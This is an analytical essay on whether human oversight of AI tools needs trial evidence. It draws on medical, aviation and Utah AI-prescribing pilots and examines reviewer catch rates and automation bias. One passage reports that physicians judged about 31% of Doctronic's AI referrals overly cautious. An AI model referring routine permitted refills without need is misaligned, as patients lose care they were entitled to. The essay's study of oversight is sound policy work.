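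A 2016 US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The law relies on professionals being able to check the recommendations, but doesn't require anyone to show that they do check or that they catch errors. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, and companies seeking FDA clearance for such software often submit studies of doctors reading images with and without it. These studies provide evidence about people using the tool, but like any access trial, they don't reveal the catch rate.

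AI developers write their own rules for handling dangerous capabilities, called safety frameworks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to assess internally whether safeguards work well enough before releasing a highly capable model, but it doesn't require a trial of the people who review the model's work. AI developers do use trials with human participants to study whether AI could help people cause serious harm. Kelly and colleagues note that Anthropic and the UK government's AI institute use the term "uplift" mainly for such studies.

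### The case for requiring evidence

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and found two flaws. First, people mostly cannot do the checking that the policies expect. Second, the policies legitimize faulty or controversial algorithms, because a promise of human review makes it easier for an agency to adopt one. If the algorithm harms somebody, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who was supposed to catch the mistake.

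Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to support its planned oversight with empirical evidence. The public would review this justification before the agency could adopt the algorithm. Without evidence that the oversight works, the agency could not defend the algorithm by promising oversight. Green doesn't insist that all of this evidence come from randomized trials.

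The trials above support much of Green's first point, since reviewers in many of them missed a large share of the AI's errors. They did not test his second point, which is about politics. In-Mind cites research that supports one step in that argument, that people are more willing to accept AI when a human is involved. If patients accept an AI tool only because a doctor signs off on its diagnoses, and the doctor rarely catches a mistake, they could be worse off than with no oversight.

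Medicine provides a precedent for distrusting safeguards that merely sound sensible. In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with many irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, so many prescribed drugs that suppressed these heartbeats. Two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the irregular heartbeats but increased deaths in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which reported its main results in 1991. Of the 755 patients who received either drug, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 who received a placebo.

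An earlier generation of software for reading mammograms is a closer parallel. American clinics had used it widely for years before Lehman and colleagues (2015) compared how 271 radiologists performed with and without it. The radiologists found 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it, with nearly the same false alarm rates. The study was not randomized, but the researchers found no sign of the benefit that had justified the software's cost.

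The comparison with drugs is limited, however, because a drug can do harm through biology that nobody understands. A reviewer makes an AI's answers less accurate mainly by changing correct ones. Researchers can measure these false overrides directly, so they can discover harmful oversight without waiting for deaths.

### The case against a general requirement

A trial for every AI system would be slow and expensive, and the developer might retire the model soon after the results came out. Large companies could pay for repeated trials more easily than a small clinic or a new competitor. If the law banned AI tools until a trial was complete, patients would meanwhile go without any benefit the tools offered, which matters most where no specialist is available.

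Requiring trials could also create false confidence. A trial would need millions of cases to detect very rare harms. A regulator that insisted on a trial would probably receive a much smaller one, find no serious harm in it, and approve the system even though the trial was too small to detect such harms.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) raises a different objection, that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect risks that are hard to study. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation, and Casper and colleagues see a similar danger with AI. Companies hold much of the evidence about their own systems, so a government that waits for proof may be relying on companies that have little reason to provide it. Casper and colleagues also propose 15 goals for regulation that would produce more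 evidence.

Their argument is compatible with Green's, although the two sound like opposites. Tobacco companies wanted proof of harm before anyone restricted cigarettes, so cigarettes stayed on the market while evidence was missing. Green wants evidence that oversight works before an agency uses it to justify an algorithm, which would keep the algorithm out of use until that evidence exists. A government could follow both arguments by requiring companies to report incidents and test their reviewers, without waiting for a trial to prove that such rules are necessary.

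The objection does count against one version of the trial requirement. If a government refused to mandate any human review until a trial had shown that it worked, AI systems would meanwhile run without review, which could be worse than imperfect review, especially for an AI that is often wrong.

### Is oversight like a parachute?

Some safeguards work so obviously that nobody needs a trial. Smith and Pell (2003) made this point in the medical journal *BMJ* with a satirical article reporting that no randomized trial had shown that parachutes prevent death. In *When are randomised trials unnecessary?*, Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues (2007) argue that ordinary observation is enough when an effect is much larger than any bias that randomization would remove. They suggest that bias is very unlikely to explain a tenfold difference in the rate of an outcome, and give insulin for diabetes as an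 example of a treatment with an obvious effect.

Human review can reduce errors tenfold only if reviewers catch at least 90% of them and almost never override a right answer. The lung pathologists described above caught only about a fifth of the AI's errors, and DocBot's imaginary doctors lowered the error rate by a factor of only about 1.2. A hospital could easily mistake a change of that size for the effect of easier cases or more careful staff.

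A few parts of oversight are like parachutes, in that nobody needs a trial to show that they work. If software can't delete a database until somebody clicks "approve", it won't delete the database without a click. A stop button on a machine is similar. But a trial can help show whether people read before they click "approve", or notice in time that they should press the stop button. Many descriptions of oversight mix the claim that a control works with the claim that people will use it well, and the obvious reliability of the control can make human attention seem more reliable than it is.

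Even a randomized trial of parachutes can mislead. Yeh and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 23 people to jump from an aircraft with either a parachute or an empty backpack, and found no difference in deaths or major injuries because the aircraft was parked on the ground. A trial of AI review that contains only obvious, harmless errors could mislead in much the same way.

### Assurance without large trials

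Aviation has become very safe without randomized trials of most of its safeguards. Under American and European rules, a failure that would crash a large airliner should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. To show this by testing, the rule of three would require three billion flight hours without such a failure, which would take a single aircraft more than 340,000 years. Engineers instead analyse the aircraft part by part, estimate how often each part fails, and add backups so that no single failure causes a crash. Pilots practise emergencies in simulators, and investigators study accidents and near misses so that manufacturers and airlines can change designs and training.

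This approach depends on assumptions about what people will do, and wrong assumptions can be fatal, as they were in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people. A faulty sensor could cause the aircraft's software to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and correct it. In 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested pilots' responses to the unwanted movement in a simulator, but not together with the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off.

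That safety analysis relied on pilots as the human oversight and overestimated how often they would catch a problem. Testing a few dozen crews with all the alarms sounding might have revealed this, without a trial large enough to count crashes. For AI, too, it may be enough to test the weakest assumption under realistic conditions. A hospital whose safety plan relies on nurses to notice a wrong dose could test this by planting wrong doses during a busy simulated shift.

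Makers of medical devices use a similar method called usability testing. They list the tasks where a mistake could seriously harm a patient, then watch people attempt those tasks with the finished device. FDA guidance from 2016 recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. If a problem affects a share *p* of users, the chance that it occurs at least once among *n* participants is

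1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With 15 participants, a problem that affects one user in ten has a 79% chance of appearing, but one that affects one user in a hundred has only a 14% chance.

Usability tests are much better at rejecting a bad design than at proving a good one. If 8 of 15 nurses miss a fatal dose on a new display, the manufacturer should change the display, and running a trial with a thousand nurses first would be wasteful. If all 15 catch it, the true miss rate could still be as high as 18%. Because everyone uses the same display, the test also can't show how much changing it would help.

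### Trials as one part of the evidence

Regulators can match the evidence to the claim rather than require trials for every claim or for none. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding forms of effective oversight: humans take over when the AI fails, they detect and correct its errors, or they and the AI do better together than either does alone. A simulator test of how quickly people take control may be enough to support a claim about the first. The second requires measuring how often people catch the AI's errors and how often they override it when it is right. The third requires comparing the pair with both the human alone and the AI alone.

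Mourão and Juliasse propose a standard for health care that they call earned delegation. A hospital could give an LLM clinical authority only if the evidence was proportionate to the risk, clinicians had enough time and power to override it, and named people were responsible for each foreseeable failure. For a high-risk tool, such as a chatbot that decides how urgently patients need care, the hospital would first test the tool on local patients without using its answers in their care. It would repeat the test whenever the model changed.

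They also want hospitals to monitor how often clinicians override the tool, and to look into any unexplained drift towards near-total agreement. This costs much less than a trial, but it doesn't show whether clinicians agree more often because they have stopped checking or because the AI has improved. Planting a few errors would help distinguish these explanations. No hospital has yet tested the standard, which Mourão and Juliasse illustrate with an invented example.

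If trials are to be part of the evidence, people who weren't involved need to be able to judge them. Kelly and colleagues offer 33 guidelines for this, which funders and regulators could use as a checklist or partly turn into formal requirements. Researchers should decide in advance how large an effect would matter in practice, report any departures from their plan, and name the settings to which the results should not be applied. The strength of a claim should also depend on how much others can verify:

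| Level | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | Researchers report which open-science practices they followed |
| Sharing | They make the data, code and plan available |
| Verification | An independent party checks that the materials are complete and the code produces the results |
| Repeatability | Others reanalyse the data or repeat the study with new participants |

Kelly and colleagues cite evidence that about a quarter of articles in fields that require data and code sharing contain non-trivial coding errors. A shared dataset could settle, for example, whether correct and wrong verdicts were swapped in one analysis of the forced reflection trial by Ghosh and colleagues. But Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following their guidelines improves research, and that small teams may lack the resources to follow them. The guidelines are for trials of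 access to AI, so a regulator interested in oversight would need to ask explicitly for catch rates and false override rates.

Medicine already has narrower reporting rules. CONSORT-AI, from 2020, adds 14 items to the standard checklist for randomized trials. Researchers should state which version of the AI they used, how its output contributed to decisions, and what any analysis of its errors found. DECIDE-AI, from 2022, covers small studies done in real clinics before a large trial. Its items include how often users agreed with the AI, why they departed from its advice, and how their use changed as they gained experience. Both guidelines help readers see what happened in a study, but a poor trial can still follow them fully. Mourão and Juliasse also point out that reporting guidelines don't oblige a hospital to act on the results.

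### Acne prescriptions in Utah

A pilot in Utah shows what happens when a regulator makes oversight depend on results but doesn't run a trial. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes the state's decision to let an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments. Patients fill out a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone, and the AI decides whether to prescribe a cream or gel. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's plan for physician review:

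| Stage | Patients | Review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a clinician |

The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To move on, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

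The requirement of no serious adverse events can stop a very dangerous system, but it can't establish that a system is safe:

| True rate of serious harm | Chance of seeing none in 100 patients | Chance of seeing none in 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 95% |

If 500 patients have no serious adverse event, the true rate is probably below 6 in 1,000. That is a weak guarantee for a treatment that could reach many thousands of people. Acne creams also rarely cause serious harm, so even an AI that made many mistakes would probably pass this test. Its more likely mistakes are prescribing something useless or treating another skin disease as acne, and patients may not notice either for months.

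The agreement target is more informative about common mistakes. An AI whose prescriptions physicians would approve only 90% of the time has about a 6% chance of reaching 95% agreement in 100 cases. If physicians approve 95 of an AI's 100 prescriptions, the confidence interval for its true agreement rate runs from about 89% to 98%. If they approve 475 of 500, the interval narrows to 93–97%.

Physicians can agree with the AI when it is wrong, however. If they see its prescription before forming their own view, automation bias will raise the agreement rate. Physicians who approved everything without looking would agree with it 100% of the time, so the pilot would move to lighter review even though no one was checking the prescriptions. The state could prevent this by asking physicians to choose a treatment before they see the AI's choice, or by adding invented patients with wrong prescriptions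 to their queue.

KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the company tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, according to its chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul. With reliable diagnoses for comparison, that many cases are enough to estimate the AI's error rate quite precisely, but they don't show how well physicians catch those errors.

### How to count agreement

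The definition of agreement can matter a lot, as results from an earlier Utah pilot show. In that pilot, an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for 191 common drugs. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* covers the first five months, when physicians still checked every case. The AI approved 72% of requests, and physicians agreed with 91% of these approvals. It referred the other 28% to a clinician, and physicians agreed with 69% of these referrals, calling the rest overly cautious. Overall, physicians agreed with about 85% of the AI's decisions.

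When a physician wanted more information before renewing a prescription, a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of the cases the AI had approved, at least one physician considered the renewal appropriate. But getting a second opinion only in disputed cases can raise the agreement rate and cannot lower it. Second physicians might have objected to some of the undisputed renewals if they had reviewed those too. Under a 95% target like Nolla's, the same results would fail at 91% and pass at 97%.

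Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews, and the sample was small, although the state has started an independent review. In an update about three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but also no robust evidence of benefit. The state's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it began, and in April 2026 it asked for the pilot to be suspended. The office has since formed a working group with the board, and board members helped develop the acne pilot.

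Neither pilot had to start with a trial. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products* asks applicants for any evidence that their product will work, such as academic literature, earlier testing or FDA clearance. Utah relies partly on other protections. *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) sets a 12-month term for the acne pilot, prevents Nolla from using its terms of service to escape liability for physical harm, and states that the pilot is not a state endorsement of the company's AI. Liability gives the company more reason to avoid mistakes that patients can trace to it than to look for mistakes that nobody notices.

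### What a randomized comparison would add

The three stages of the acne pilot run one after another, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of lighter review. Patients who join in the first month may differ from those who join in the sixth, and the company may have improved the AI in between. If problems stayed rare in the third stage, lighter review might be just as good, or improvements to the AI might have offset the harm it caused.

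The state could keep the first 100 patients under full review as a basic safety check. After that, it could randomly assign each new patient to review before the prescription, review afterwards, or the 10% sample. Dermatologists who didn't know which group each patient was in would later examine the patients' photographs and records and judge whether the treatment was right. The state could also compare how long patients in each group waited for treatment, since review before the prescription may delay it.

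This would require more patients than the current stages include. Suppose 5% of patients end up with a wrong prescription under full review. The state would need about 1,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 7.5% under lighter review. With 250 per group, it could reliably detect only a rise to about 12% or more. The state would also have to decide how large a rise it would accept in exchange for saving physicians' time, as the Swedish screening researchers did with their 20% margin.

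Even with 1,500 patients per group, a trial could not reliably detect serious harm at a rate of 1 in 10,000. To guard against such harm, the state would have to rely on choosing low-risk drugs, following up on side effects, and its power to end the pilot. The monthly 10% sample would miss any single mistake nine times out of ten, but it would be more likely to include a mistake that the AI repeats. If 1% of prescriptions had the same error, a monthly sample of 100 would include at least one of them about 63% of the time, though the physician would still have to notice the error.

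### Where the two sides disagree

Much of the dispute is about who should bear the burden of proof. Green would place it on the agency that wants to use an algorithm. Utah lets a company start without proof that its oversight works but requires it to supply data as it operates. The right choice depends partly on who has the information and who suffers if it is missing. A company can plant errors in the work its reviewers check, to see whether they catch them, much more easily than a patient can discover that the reviewers weren't paying attention. That is a good reason to put the burden on the company.

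Whether people can undo a deployment also matters. A patient can stop using an acne cream, and Utah can let a 12-month agreement expire. Learning from real use is reasonable in such cases, if somebody measures what happens. It is harder to justify when a mistake sends somebody to jail, or when a company publishes a model's weights, which it can't take back. METR's proposal for a trial every six months also assumes that a company can still tighten its safeguards afterwards.

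People on the two sides also often have different dangers in mind. Those who want trials tend to point to common errors, such as wrong diagnoses, which trials can measure at a reasonable cost. Those who consider trials inadequate may be thinking of a rare disaster, which even a very large trial would probably miss. It is fair to demand trial-grade evidence for the claim that doctors catch most of an AI's wrong diagnoses. A trial can also test how attentively a programmer supervises an AI agent, but a company that relies on the programmer to stop the agent from destroying its records also needs backups that work when the programmer fails.

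One workable rule would let a company use an AI without a trial of its reviewers, but require the company to assume in its safety analysis that they catch no errors until it has evidence of how often they catch errors and how often they override correct answers. The company would have to test the reviewers first only if the AI wasn't safe enough without them. Assuming that reviewers catch nothing could still be too generous, because reviewers who override many correct answers make the results worse than no review would.
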